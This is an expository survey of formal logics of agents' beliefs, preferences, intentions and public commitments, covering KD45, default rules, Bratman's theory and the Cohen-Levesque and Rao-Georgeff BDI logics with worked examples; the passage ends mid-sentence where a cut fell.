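# Preferences, intentions, beliefs and public commitments in formal models of agents

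## The parts of a formal model of an agent

A formal model of an agent describes, in logic or mathematics, what the agent thinks, wants, plans and has publicly said, and gives rules that connect these to what it does. The agent may be a person, a computer program or a player in a game. Most of these models contain several *attitudes*, which relate the agent to a possible state of affairs. A belief is the agent's view of how things are. A preference ranks one state of affairs or action above another, and a desire is a favourable attitude to a single state of affairs. An intention is a settled plan to bring something about, and the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that it does not reduce to beliefs and desires. A public commitment is what others can hold the agent to because of what it has said, whether or not the agent believes what it said.

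In *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish two ways software designers use such models. A program can contain the logical language and reason in it about what to do, or the designer can keep the language outside the program and use it to specify how the program should behave and to check that it does. One language rarely suits both uses, because a program acting in real time needs fast computation, while a designer must be able to describe complicated behaviour. Singh, Rao and Georgeff add that some practitioners find formal methods no help at all.

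The models also explain why agents act. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and prefers to stay dry. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015; BDI stands for belief, desire and intention) connects this kind of explanation with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

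Conversation is harder to model because a hearer has to work out a speaker's state of mind from words that may be selfish or false. *A Cognitive Model for Conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2012) takes examples from chat recordings of an online version of *The Settlers of Catan*, a board game whose players trade resources such as clay, wood and wheat while competing to win. One player asks whether anyone has clay to trade. Another answers that he has only one and is holding on to it. His answer is a refusal, and understanding why he refuses requires knowing his preferences as well as his words.

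### Belief and possible worlds

Logicians usually represent belief by means of *possible worlds*, the different ways things might be. Take a Settlers player, Ann, who wonders how much clay her opponent Ben holds, and suppose that only three worlds matter:

- w0, where Ben has no clay
- w1, where he has one clay
- w2, where he has two

Ann saw Ben pick up clay and has not seen him spend it. That rules out w0 for her and leaves w1 and w2 open. "Ben has clay" is true in both open worlds, so Ann believes that Ben has clay. "Ben has exactly one clay" is true in w1 and false in w2, so she believes neither it nor its negation.

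An agent believes a sentence φ, written Bφ, if and only if φ holds in every world compatible with its beliefs. An *accessibility relation* records, for each world, which worlds are compatible with what the agent believes there. B is a *modal operator*, a symbol that turns a sentence into a new sentence about the agent's attitude to it. ¬Bφ means that the agent does not believe φ, whereas B¬φ means that it believes φ is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the same interpretation for knowledge, with K in place of B.

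The actual world need not be among those that an agent's beliefs leave open. If Ben lost his clay while Ann was looking away, w0 is the actual world and her belief is false. Knowledge, unlike belief, must be true, so in a logic of knowledge every world has to be accessible from itself, as the textbook *Logic 2* explains.

### Four conditions on an attitude

A modeller can make certain general formulas true by restricting the accessibility relation. Four of these formulas recur in the logic of agents and have traditional labels.

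**K (closure under consequence)** is the condition B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ). If Ann believes that Ben has clay and that anyone with clay can trade it, she believes that Ben can trade it. This condition needs no restriction, because if both premises hold in every open world, so does the conclusion.

**Axiom D**, Bφ → ¬B¬φ, rules out contradictory beliefs. For example, Ann does not believe both that Ben has clay and that he has none. The axiom holds if at least one world is always open. If no worlds were open, every sentence would trivially hold in all of them, and Ann would believe everything.

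**Axiom 4, awareness of one's own attitudes,** is Bφ → BBφ. If Ann believes that Ben has clay, she believes that she believes it. Suppose instead that w0 is actual and that w1 and w2 are open from it, but that w0 and w2 are open from w2. In w2, Ann would not believe that Ben has clay, because he has none in w0. Since w2 is open to her, she cannot rule out that she lacks this belief, though she has it. Logicians exclude such cases by making the relation transitive, so that whatever is open from an open world is itself open.

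**5, awareness of absent attitudes:** ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ. If Ann does not believe that Ben has exactly one clay, she believes that she does not believe it. This fails if w1 and w2 are both open to her but only w1 is open from w1, because in w1 she would believe that Ben has exactly one. To prevent this, we require that any two worlds open from the same world be open from each other, a property called Euclideanness.

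Together the four make up KD45, which Meyer and colleagues describe as the standard logic of belief. Singh, Rao and Georgeff list symmetry instead of transitivity among the conditions on belief, but that cannot be right, because beliefs can be false. If accessibility is symmetric and Euclidean, and every world has at least one world accessible from it, then every world is accessible from itself and every belief is true.

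These are idealisations, and K causes the most serious problem. Under K and the worlds reading, anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem that follows from them. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. A modeller can avoid it by storing an explicit list of the sentences the agent believes, but Singh, Rao and Georgeff point out that such lists do not naturally support inferences from one attitude to another. They also regard condition 5 as a strong assumption for agents with limited powers. Most of the logics of action and dialogue keep the idealisation because it supports these inferences.

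### Preferences as a ranking

A set of open worlds is enough to represent an agent's beliefs, but representing her preferences requires an order. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, define strict preference, written ≻, as a relation over outcomes, which include actions (buying a car) and states (owning one). The relation is asymmetric (an agent who prefers tea to coffee does not prefer coffee to tea), transitive (if she also prefers coffee to water, she prefers tea to water) and irreflexive (she does not prefer any outcome to itself).

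Irreflexivity follows from asymmetry. Asymmetry is the formula A ≻ B → ¬(B ≻ A), and substituting A for B gives A ≻ A → ¬(A ≻ A), so A ≻ A can never hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, asymmetry is usually taken as part of the meaning of "strict preference". Transitivity matters more for prediction. If an agent ranked tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, she would have no best option among the three, and we could not predict her choice from the ranking. *Preference Logic* (Liu and van der Torre, 2025) credits the logicians Halldén and von Wright with laying the foundations for the study of such relations.

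Desire has only one object, where preference has two, but it can be treated as a preference for that object over its absence. To desire φ is then to prefer φ to ¬φ, written φ ≻ ¬φ. Cadilhac and colleagues give the example of a smoker, who prefers smoking to not smoking, s ≻ ¬s. She may also prefer a peaceful life to one in which her friends nag her, p ≻ ¬p, while believing that smoking normally brings the nagging. Asymmetry allows her to have both preferences, since it forbids only holding a preference together with its reverse. Her beliefs bring the two desires into conflict, so she has to decide which matters more.

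Preferences also differ in what they rest on. Someone may prefer fish to meat because she likes the taste. That preference is *intrinsic*: it does not depend on beliefs about what eating fish leads to. Someone else prefers fish because he believes that avoiding meat will lower his cholesterol, and his preference is *extrinsic*. Decision theory keeps the two in separate places. A reward function R gives the intrinsic value of each state, whether or not the agent thinks it can get there. Extrinsic preference comes from expected utility, which weights those rewards by the agent's beliefs:

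EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a, e) · R(s′)

Here a is an action, e the evidence, and the sum runs over the states s′ that the action might lead to.

Suppose the second diner gives low cholesterol a reward of 10 and high cholesterol 0, and thinks the chance of low cholesterol is 0.6 with fish and 0.3 with meat. Fish then scores 6 and meat 3. If his doctor convinces him that the chance is 0.3 either way, the scores are equal and he no longer prefers fish. The same news does not change the first diner's preference. So two people who order the same meal can respond differently to the same information, and their orders alone would not show this difference. Intrinsic preferences can change too, but not through a change in beliefs. Cadilhac and colleagues describe an ex-smoker whose craving turns into aversion after months without cigarettes, while her beliefs stay the same.

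### Default rules

A model also needs rules for inferring an agent's attitudes from its other attitudes and from what it says, and nearly all such rules have exceptions. People normally believe what they say, but they sometimes lie, and a single lie would contradict a theory that treated the rule as a strict implication. A *default rule*, written A > B and read "if A, then normally B", can remain true when A holds and B does not.

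*Commitments, Beliefs and Intentions in Dialogue*, by Asher and Lascarides, gives the reading of A > B in terms of worlds. For each world, a function picks out the worlds that count as normal for A, and A > B is true if B holds in all of them. A world in which someone lies is then not one of the normal worlds for speaking.

*Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides 2013) reconstructs the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative talk using rules that include Sincerity and Competence. Sincerity is the rule that an agent who says φ normally believes φ. Competence is the rule that someone who thinks a speaker believes φ normally comes to believe φ too. Suppose Ben tells Ann that he has no clay. If Ann knows nothing else, she infers that he believes it, and then believes it herself. But if she has just watched him pick up two clay cards and assumes that players know their own cards,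 she already thinks he believes he has clay. The conclusion of Sincerity would contradict this, so she does not draw it. The rule stays in the model and can still apply to the next thing Ben says.

When two defaults conflict, the more specific one takes precedence, a rule logicians call the Penguin Principle. Birds normally fly but penguins normally do not, so we presume that a penguin does not fly, even though it is a bird. A modeller of Settlers could add a default that players are normally bluffing when they deny holding the one resource an opponent needs to win. This default would override Sincerity only in those situations.

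Default reasoning requires extra computation to check whether each conclusion is consistent with everything else in the model. Asher and Lascarides therefore keep their logic simple enough to be decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine in a finite number of steps whether a conclusion follows.

The same conditional gives desire an exact meaning. Let OK label the worlds that are good outcomes for the agent. Then φ ≻ ¬φ stands for

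¬(φ > ¬OK) ∧ (¬φ > ¬OK)

The formula means that outcomes without φ are normally not good, and that this is not true of outcomes with φ. Desire is therefore asymmetric, because the opposite desire, ¬φ ≻ φ, would require φ > ¬OK, which contradicts the first half of the formula.

### The notation, and why the attitudes stay apart

Asher and Lascarides combine preferences, intentions, beliefs and public commitments in a single language. Subscripts identify the agent and, for commitments, the audience. They can be left out when only one agent is under discussion.

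| Attitude | Notation | Reading | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Bφ | The agent believes φ | K, D, 4, 5 |
| Intention | Iφ | The agent intends to bring about a state in which φ holds | K, D; the agent intends φ exactly when it believes that it does |
| Public commitment | Pφ | The agent has publicly committed itself to φ | K, 4, 5; no D, because a speaker can declare anything, contradictions included |
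| Desire | φ ≻ ¬φ | The agent prefers φ to its absence | Those of a strict ranking |

A modeller who merges an agent's private attitudes will misjudge what the agent does next. Singh, Rao and Georgeff describe someone who desires to win a lottery and intends to buy a ticket, but does not believe that he will ever win. A modeller who treated his desire as a belief would expect him to be spending the prize already, and one who treated it as an intention would expect him to be working out how to make his number come up, but he will do neither. Merging preference with intention also hides why people disagree. In an exchange that Asher and Lascarides analyse, A suggests going to a restaurant by car, B objects that there is no parking, and A suggests the bus. Both want to eat there, and they differ only in their beliefs about the best way to get there. The Settlers player who keeps his one clay,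 by contrast, could hand it over but prefers not to. A model with a single entry for "what the agent wants" would record two refusals of the same kind. A model that separates preference, belief and intention predicts that a new plan will win over B, and that the clay owner will need a better offer.

Merging what an agent says with what it believes causes a different error. In another Settlers game, a player asks for clay and an opponent who has two replies, "Sorry have none of that!" If the modeller converts every assertion directly into a belief, the model will represent her as believing she has no clay and wrongly predict that she makes no plans to use any. If the modeller records only her private belief, the model will omit her answer. She is publicly committed to that answer even if the other players know it is false, and they can challenge her about it when she puts clay on the table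 two turns later. The model therefore needs both the public commitment, P(no clay), and the private belief, B(clay). Sincerity, the default rule for inferring a belief from a commitment, should not apply in her case.

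## What an intention adds to a preference

Someone can prefer a weekend in Paris to a weekend at home for years without buying a ticket. If she intends to go next spring, we expect her to pick dates, book a hotel and turn down other invitations. Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains this difference by the role an intention plays in a person's later thinking. Meyer and colleagues summarise his view as follows: desires and intentions both motivate action, but a desire only influences what the agent does, while an intention controls it unless something interferes. People need intentions because they have little time to think when they act, and because they have to coordinate their actions with other people and with their own other plans.

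### Bratman's roles as tests

An intention settles the question of what to do. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) describe someone who wavers between a hamburger and a slice of pizza and decides on the hamburger. When the waiter comes, she orders it without deliberating again. So one test for an intention is to ask the agent again what she will do. An agent with only preferences must compare the options before answering, but one with an intention already has the answer.

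Intentions also resist reconsideration. One can test for this by changing the options slightly after the decision. Suppose Ann has decided to take the train to Paris and the flight then becomes a little cheaper. Her preference between train and plane may reverse as soon as she hears of it, but she will normally still intend to take the train, because she has stopped comparing fares. She may lose some money this way, but she does not have to work out the best journey again every morning until she leaves. A more important change would make her reconsider, such as an invitation to speak at an important conference on the same weekend.

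An agent who intends something also has to work out how to do it. Plans start incomplete. Ann first intends only to go to Paris, later to go by train, and later still to take the metro to the station. Munindar Singh's chapter *Intentions* states the requirement that Bratman calls means-ends coherence: anyone who intends an end should also intend whatever she believes she must do to reach it. Telling an agent about a necessary step therefore tests whether she has an intention or only a preference. If Ann intends to go and learns that her passport has expired, she should either plan to renew it or give up the trip. If she would merely like to be in Paris, she can leave the passport expired without being inconsistent.

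The difference between preferences and intentions is clearest when options are incompatible. Malle and Knobe imagine a woman who wants to attend a talk at 3 p.m. and also wants to go running at 3 p.m., though she knows she cannot do both. There is nothing wrong with her wanting both, but she makes a mistake if she *intends* to do both. Bratman requires that, other things being equal, an agent be able to do everything she intends in a world where her beliefs are true. The phrase "other things being equal" allows for exceptions. If Ann believes that she will not go to the shop today, going conflicts with that belief, but she may still decide to go because her decision would change the belief.

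Philosophers disagree about whether an agent who intends to do something must believe that she will do it. Malle and Knobe cite some who think she must, and others who think she can intend it even when she is certain she will fail. Singh's chapter takes Bratman's middle position, that an agent cannot intend p while believing that p will not happen, but can intend p without believing that it will. On this view, a sprinter can intend to break a record even if she thinks she probably won't.

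### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) builds a logic from Bratman's account by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. It defines intention in terms of belief, choice, time and action, even though Bratman had argued against such a reduction.

Each possible world in their logic is a complete, unbranching history. The agent chooses the histories she wants to be in from those compatible with her beliefs. I write Cφ for "φ holds in every history the agent has chosen", ◇φ for "φ holds now or at some later time" and □φ for "φ holds from now on".

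Suppose Ann considers three histories possible:

- h1, where she takes the train to Paris and it rains there
- h2, where she flies to Paris and it rains there
- h3, where she stays at home and it rains in Paris anyway

Ann chooses h1 and h2. She is in Paris at some point in both, so C◇(Ann is in Paris) is true. Her plan is still partial, because she takes the train in only one of them and C◇(Ann takes the train) is therefore false.

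It rains in both chosen histories too, so C◇(rain in Paris) is true, although Ann would much rather have sunshine. This follows from the *realism* condition, which requires every chosen history to be one that the agent believes possible. Whatever holds in all the histories she believes possible then holds in all those she has chosen:

Bφ → Cφ

Cohen and Levesque write GOAL for C, which can mislead readers because a goal is ordinarily something the agent has decided to pursue, and Ann is not pursuing rain. Realism makes more sense as a limit on choice. If Ann believes that Paris will have no sun all weekend, she can wish for sun, but she cannot choose a history that contains it.

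Three definitions lead from choice to intention. I give them in the simplified form that Meyer and colleagues use, and discuss the differences below.

1. **Achievement goal.** The agent believes that φ is false now and chooses that it will be true later: B¬φ ∧ C◇φ.
2. **Persistent goal.** The agent has φ as an achievement goal and keeps it until she believes that φ is true (Bφ) or that it never will be (B□¬φ).
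3. **Intention.** The agent has φ as a persistent goal and believes that at some point she will bring φ about by an action of her own.

Being in Paris meets all three definitions if Ann holds on to the plan. Rain in Paris is an achievement goal if she believes it is dry there now, and it may even be a persistent goal if the forecast never changes. It should fail the definition of intention, because Ann does not make it rain. But the formula is weaker than its wording. It requires only that Ann do something after which φ is true, so rain meets the definition if she expects to button her coat just before the first drops fall. The logic represents what comes after an action but does not separately represent what the action causes.

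These definitions imply the discharge rule, by which an intention ends once the agent believes it achieved or impossible. If Ann comes to believe that she is in Paris, she no longer believes that she is not, since her beliefs are consistent, so she no longer has the achievement goal. If she comes to believe that she will never get there, then by realism she never gets there in any history she chooses, so C◇(Ann is in Paris) is false. In both cases the intention ends whether or not she decides to end it, while a preference can survive either change in belief.

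In the 3 p.m. test, the logic also correctly allows the woman to desire both the talk and the run but not to intend both. If she intended both, both would happen in every history she had chosen. She believes that no possible history contains both, and realism limits her choice to possible histories, so she would have none left to choose. She can desire both because each desire only ranks an outcome above its absence.

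The definitions Cohen and Levesque use in *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory* also require the agent to *know* that she will not drop the goal early. They add an escape clause to a persistent goal, a condition q whose falsity releases the agent. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the need for this clause with a student who comes home late without his key and plans to climb the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall, and still could, but he no longer has a reason to. If q is "the door is locked", which is now false, he is free to drop the plan.

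The third difference is that an intention cannot be fulfilled by accident. To intend an action, the agent must be committed to doing it while believing that she is about to do it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) retells a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, the intention makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The nephew has caused his uncle's death, but he did not do what he intended.

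The logic leaves out one of the roles Bratman gives to intentions. Meyer and colleagues point out that it has no account of how an agent refines "go to Paris" into "take the train" and then into "take the metro to the station". It can describe Ann before and after each decision, but it does not explain why having the first intention should make her look for the next.

### Rao and Georgeff's separate operator

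Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intention as primitive in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. They give belief, goal and intention separate operators and add conditions that connect the three.

Rao and Georgeff also define worlds differently. Each world is a tree with one past and many possible futures, and its branches are the actions open to the agent. They compare this with a decision tree, which decision theorists use to separate choice from chance. The agent's options are branches within one world, while different chance outcomes are represented by separate worlds. Ann's choice between train and plane would be two branches, and her ignorance of whether the railway workers will strike would be represented by two worlds. A statement about the future is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them.

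The main condition connecting beliefs, goals and intentions is *strong realism*. Each world that the agent believes possible must contain a goal world, formed by cutting away some of its branches, and each goal world must contain an intention world. The agent thus moves from what she could do, to what she would like to do, to what she has committed herself to trying. One consequence is that if her goal is for some option to be open to her, she believes that it is open.

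Rao and Georgeff's implication from goal to belief covers options, such as "there is a way for me to get to Paris", which Cohen and Levesque's logic cannot express directly because its histories never branch. The implication is therefore not the reverse of Cohen and Levesque's condition that belief implies goal, although it looks like it.

Because intention has its own operator, a modeller can decide separately how stubborn an agent should be. Rao and Georgeff describe three strategies:

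- A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded.
- A *single-minded* agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer believes that success is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps it until it believes that it has succeeded or success is no longer among its goals.

Suppose Ann loses interest in Paris after booking. If she is open-minded she can cancel, and if she is single-minded she goes anyway. The open-minded strategy needs no separate rule for dropping intentions the agent comes to believe are impossible, because under strong realism an agent who stops believing that something is possible also stops having it as a goal. Strong realism also prevents an agent from intending what it believes impossible, so a blindly committed Ann must go on believing that she can get to Paris, whatever the evidence. Rao and Georgeff prove that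 such an agent always ends up believing that it has succeeded, provided it does not postpone its intentions forever, but they do not prove that it actually succeeds.

Cohen and Levesque's agent without an escape clause is close to the single-minded one, but the two respond differently to doubt. Suppose a rumour of a strike leaves Ann unsure whether she can get there. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, she must stay committed to the trip until she believes she will never get there. A single-minded agent may drop the trip as soon as she stops believing she can get there.

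### Does intending the filling mean intending the pain?

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt, but it seems wrong to say that she intends the pain. Rao and Georgeff call the general difficulty the side-effect problem. Both logics represent attitudes by sets of worlds, and in any set of worlds where the filling happens and fillings hurt, the pain happens too.

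In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a patient who wants a tooth filled chooses only histories in which she has the filling. The realism condition limits her to histories she believes possible. In all of those the filling comes with pain, so she also chooses the pain. She is not in that pain now, so it counts as an achievement goal.

The requirement of persistence keeps the patient from intending the pain only in some cases. Suppose the receptionist mentions an anaesthetic. The patient stops believing that the filling will hurt, and she can now choose a history in which it is painless. She has dropped the pain as a goal without having suffered it and without believing that she never will, so it was not a persistent goal and she did not intend it. If nobody mentions an anaesthetic and she expects the pain until the drill starts, she keeps choosing it until she has it. She also believes that going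 to the dentist will bring it about, so by the simplified definition she intends it. Cohen and Levesque's own definition counts fewer patients as intending the pain, because the patient must also know in advance that she will not drop the goal early, but a patient who is sure enough of what her dentist will do would still meet it.

The logic predicts that a patient with fixed opinions about fillings intends the pain, and that a patient who might change her mind about them does not. This distinction is wrong because neither patient wants the pain or would do anything to bring it about. Creel and colleagues concede that the logic blocks the inference "for the wrong reasons".

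Rao and Georgeff's logic gives a better result. Strong realism requires a goal world inside every world the patient believes possible, but it allows other goal worlds too. The modeller can add one where the filling is painless, and an intention world inside it. Pain is then absent from at least one intention world, so the patient does not intend it, however firmly she expects it. The logic also allows a patient who does intend the pain, as it should, since there may be such people. The drawback is that the patient believes the added goal world cannot happen.

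Other logicians have changed Cohen and Levesque's logic to similar effect. Meyer and colleagues describe a weaker form of realism, due to Sadek, in which the chosen histories need only overlap with the ones the agent believes possible. The patient's chosen histories can then include some in which the filling is painless. The 3 p.m. test still works, because the agent must choose at least one history it believes possible, and it believes no history with both the talk and the run is possible. Su and colleagues change the meaning of the preference operator, so that an agent can prefer "filling and pain" without preferring pain.

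Rao and Georgeff's logic does not explain why means and side effects differ. Suppose a patient believes that she cannot have a filling without visiting the dentist, and that she cannot have one without pain. The two beliefs have the same form, so the modeller can add an intention world (a world compatible with her intentions) where she has the filling without the visit. She would then intend the filling but not the visit, which breaks means-ends coherence. If we want her to intend the visit but not the pain, we have to add a rule that recognises means.

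Bratman's roles suggest what such a rule would depend on. Singh's chapter repeats Bratman's example of a bomber who intends to destroy a munitions plant and believes that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. If the bomber learns that the plant will survive his first attack, he has to find another way to destroy it, but he doesn't have to do the same for the school, because he only expected to destroy it and did not intend to.

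Some people would reject that verdict. Malle and Nelson (2003), writing about how the law uses these concepts, report that some people hold that anyone who knows the consequences of an action thereby intends them, while others sharply separate knowledge from intention. The disagreement may come partly from the words "intention" and "intentionally". Knobe and Burra (2006) report that people judge whether someone had an *intention* by what they think was in his mind, but also consider whether the act was good or bad when they judge whether he acted *intentionally*. Someone could therefore consistently say that the bomber destroyed the school intentionally but had no intention of destroying it. The logics in this section are about having an intention.

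### Singh's criticisms and the later repairs

Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, objects that Cohen and Levesque make intentions too hard to give up. Joe intends to go to Mars because he wants to be in the history books as a pioneer. Then he learns what the training involves and decides he does not want to go through it. He has not been to Mars, and he does not believe that going is impossible. The escape clause does not help him if q is his reason for going, since he still wants to be in the history books. We could choose a different q, such as "the training is bearable". But Cohen and Levesque do not specify what q should be, so Joe could drop his intention only because we had anticipated his problem.

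Singh argues that intentions become pointless under the obvious remedy, which is to let an agent drop an intention when carrying it out would take too many resources. The rule would amount to "intend something as long as it is worth doing". An agent who follows it has to check at every moment whether the thing is still worth doing, and intentions were supposed to spare a limited agent that checking.

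Singh's own proposal gives each intention a level of commitment, c, which is the effort the agent is prepared to spend on it. The agent sets c when it adopts the intention, based on the expected benefit, and reconsiders only when it has spent well over that amount or has run out of easy and safe things to try. His example is someone committed to being at the airport by 6 p.m. If no taxi stops, she walks to a better corner, rents a car or asks a friend for a lift, but she does not hijack a bus. The proposal also implies that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. I think the proposal answers the case of Joe, who can reconsider once the training takes more effort than he was prepared to spend. However, the proposal applies only between deliberations, and Singh does not model deliberation itself.

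In a 1992 paper he made three more technical criticisms, which Creel and colleagues summarise and try to answer. The most serious is that, in Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent can get what it wants by doing nothing. Suppose Ben has the persistent goal of finding a Roman coin in his garden. The theory assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever, so at some point Ben drops this one. If the goal has no escape clause, he can drop it only if he believes that he has found a coin or that he never will. If he never comes to believe that he never will, he must come to believe that he has found one. If such a belief is always true when he holds it, it follows that he has found a coin, and the argument is valid without assuming that he ever digs.

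Creel and colleagues also assume that agents do not procrastinate forever. Unless Ben comes to think the search is hopeless, he must at some point believe that something he is about to do will produce a coin. If he is right about that as well, he finds one because he dug for it.

The next criticism is that the theory does not let an agent intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet achieved, and the goal here is to have just done the action. After Ben digs one spadeful, he knows he has just dug one, so he cannot have that goal, and his second spadeful counts as unintentional. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for their results, which differ each time. In their example, a lumberjack means each stroke of the axe to cut deeper than the one before.

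The last criticism is that Cohen and Levesque's definition fails when an agent pursues two goals at once. To intend a sequence of actions, their agent must believe, just before starting, that it is about to carry out exactly that sequence. If Ben is digging while he keeps an eye on a stew, he does not know in advance when he will go in to stir it, so he can intend neither to dig up the coin nor to cook the stew. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of intention. A weak intention is a commitment to bring something about by one's own action, without a plan for doing it. A strong intention adds the belief that a particular action the agent is about to begin will succeed. Ben has two weak intentions and forms strong ones as he goes along.

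These repairs meet the three criticisms of 1992, but they have drawbacks. A weak intention can be fulfilled by accident, so the man who runs over his uncle has fulfilled his. Creel and colleagues accept this and rely on strong intention to exclude the case. They also acknowledge that logical omniscience and some of the side-effect problem remain. Their agents still drop a persistent goal only when they believe it achieved or impossible, so Joe cannot give up his goal of going to Mars for any other reason.

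Meyer and colleagues report that Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin found a different fault in the discharge rule. A general sends a message and believes that he will never find out whether it arrived. Cohen and Levesque's definitions allow him the achievement goal that it arrive, though he expects never to be able to discharge that goal. Herzig and Longin replace "φ will be true" with "I will believe that φ is true", so the general cannot have the goal. That seems too strict to me, because a woman who makes a will intends her niece to have the house even though she does not expect to be alive to see it.

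### Do people separate the two?

The logics assume a distinction that people may not draw. In *The distinction between desires and intentions*, Perugini and Bagozzi (2004) complain that psychologists who study attitudes often treat "desire" and "intention" as synonyms. They argue for separating the two on several grounds, including whether the person thinks she can perform the action. By then, developmental psychologists had begun to study when children learn the difference, and Malle and Knobe cite work by Schult from 1996, among others. Malle and Knobe's own studies measure which verbs adults use.

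Malle and Knobe first took about 400 sentences from a database of newspaper and magazine articles, each with a desire verb (*want*, *wish*, *hope*) or an intention verb (*intend*, *plan*, *decide*). They coded whether the thing wanted or intended concerned the agent herself. It did in 98% of the sentences with intention verbs and 63% of those with desire verbs. Coders who could not see the original verb also rated how far the agent could control the thing wanted or intended, from −2 to +2. Average ratings ranged from −0.28 to 0.24 for the three desire verbs and from 0.94 to 1.46 for the three intention verbs. The gap was smaller when Malle and Knobe counted only sentences about the agent's own actions, with averages of 0.62 for desire verbs and 1.24 for intention verbs.

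Students then read sentences with the verb missing and chose a verb for each from a list. Some pairs of sentences differed mainly in one feature that is supposed to mark an intention. The percentages are the shares of students who chose an intention verb.

| Feature | Sentence with the feature | Sentence without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own action (109 students) | "I am serious: I _____ to be back by midnight!" 82% | "I am serious: I _____ *you* to be back by midnight!" 6% |
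| A conclusion from reasoning (206 students) | Carl wants to look generous, so he _____ to make a large donation. 97% | Carl _____ to make a large donation but doesn't know much about charities. 43% |
| Commitment (206 students) | She _____ to move to Europe; she has already given notice. 84% | She _____ to move to Europe some day; it is her childhood dream. 15% |

A version of the Europe sentence that mentioned only "next year" fell in between, at 41%. Malle and Knobe take this as early evidence that people see commitment as a matter of degree, which fits Singh's levels better than an intention that is either present or absent.

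The results support Bratman's claim that an intention settles a question and commits the agent, but the support is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The students answered as part of a long questionnaire, and a few were not native speakers. Some pairs contain other clues in their wording. For example, "some day" goes naturally with *hope* whatever the speaker thinks about commitment. The choice of verb also shows how English speakers describe other people, which may differ from how those people's minds work.

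These studies also don't include the test on which the logics are most definite. Malle and Knobe expect people to find fault with someone who intends both the talk and the run, but not with someone who merely wants both. They offer this as a hypothesis for later work.

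## Preferences that outlast satisfaction or run against the facts

Asher and Lascarides note in a 2008 footnote that preferences, unlike intentions, can persist after they have come true. They add that preferences can also be contrary to fact, as when someone in a meeting prefers to be skiing right now. Suppose Clara has this preference in a meeting on Thursday, when she believes she is not skiing. On Saturday she is on the slope and believes she is skiing, but she still prefers skiing to not skiing.

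The second property needs a more careful statement, because intentions also concern things that are not yet true. On Thursday evening Clara intends to ski, though she is not skiing yet. But she cannot intend, during the meeting, to be skiing at that very moment. A preference, by contrast, can be for something that the agent believes is false and cannot change. Cadilhac and colleagues give the example of a terminally ill person who prefers to be healthy.

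### The meeting, the plan and the slope

Let s be the sentence "Clara is skiing", which is true or false at each moment. As before, the formula Is means that she intends to bring about a state in which s holds.

| Moment | Belief | Intention | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the meeting | B¬s | ¬Is | s ≻ ¬s |
| Planning the trip | B¬s | Is | s ≻ ¬s |
| On the slope | Bs | ¬Is | s ≻ ¬s |

During the meeting, Clara has no plans to ski, now or later. On the slope, she may intend to keep skiing until lunch, but that is a new intention about something she has not yet done.

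Clara's preference and her belief about s are the same in the first two rows, but by the evening she has found a way to get to the mountains. Asher and Lascarides have a default rule that an agent who prefers φ and believes she has a strategy for achieving it normally forms the intention. The third row shows that the rule needs a restriction. On Saturday Clara still prefers skiing, and she can ski, so the rule could give her back an intention she has just fulfilled. It should apply only if the agent does not believe that φ is already true.

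### Ranking worlds the agent has ruled out

Suppose the model contains three worlds, one where Clara is skiing, one where she is at home and one where she is in the meeting. Only the skiing world is a good outcome. By the earlier definition, Clara desires to ski, since outcomes without skiing are normally not good and this is not true of outcomes with skiing.

Now Clara looks around the meeting room and learns that she is not skiing. In a logic of public announcement, learning a sentence removes every world in which it is false, so the skiing world is removed. With no skiing worlds left, the statement "outcomes with skiing are normally not good" becomes trivially true, but the definition requires it to be false. Clara would therefore stop wanting to ski as soon as she learned that she was not skiing.

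When Clara is on the slope, the same operation attributes desires to her that she does not have. It removes the worlds where she is not skiing, so s ≻ ¬s remains true only because there are no ¬s worlds left to compare. Suppose she also learns that her lift pass cost 60 euros. "Clara is skiing" and "the pass cost 60 euros" now both hold in every remaining world, which makes them equivalent in the model. If she desires to be skiing, it follows that she also desires that the pass cost 60 euros.

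Both errors disappear if beliefs can change without removing worlds from the model. Asher and Lascarides start from a logic of public announcement, but their belief update keeps every world and removes only the accessibility links to worlds that conflict with the new belief. After the update, the skiing world is no longer accessible to Clara, but it is still in the model and still ranks highest.

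Souza, Moreira and Vieira (2019), in *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic*, define both kinds of operation for a single logic. Their models order worlds separately by plausibility and desirability, and the agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds. Announcing φ deletes the worlds where φ is false. A *radical upgrade* by φ keeps them but makes every world where φ is true more plausible than every world where it is false. After a radical upgrade of Clara's beliefs by ¬s, she believes that she is not skiing, and the desirability order does not change.

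The ranking should include logically possible worlds that the agent knows are not actual, but leave out those she cannot conceive of. Cadilhac and colleagues point out that one cannot desire an object without having any idea of it, so agents form preferences over new concepts only when they discover them. For example, someone who has never heard of skiing cannot prefer it to a meeting.

### A formula for admissible intentions

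Souza and colleagues use their two orders to say which things an agent may intend:

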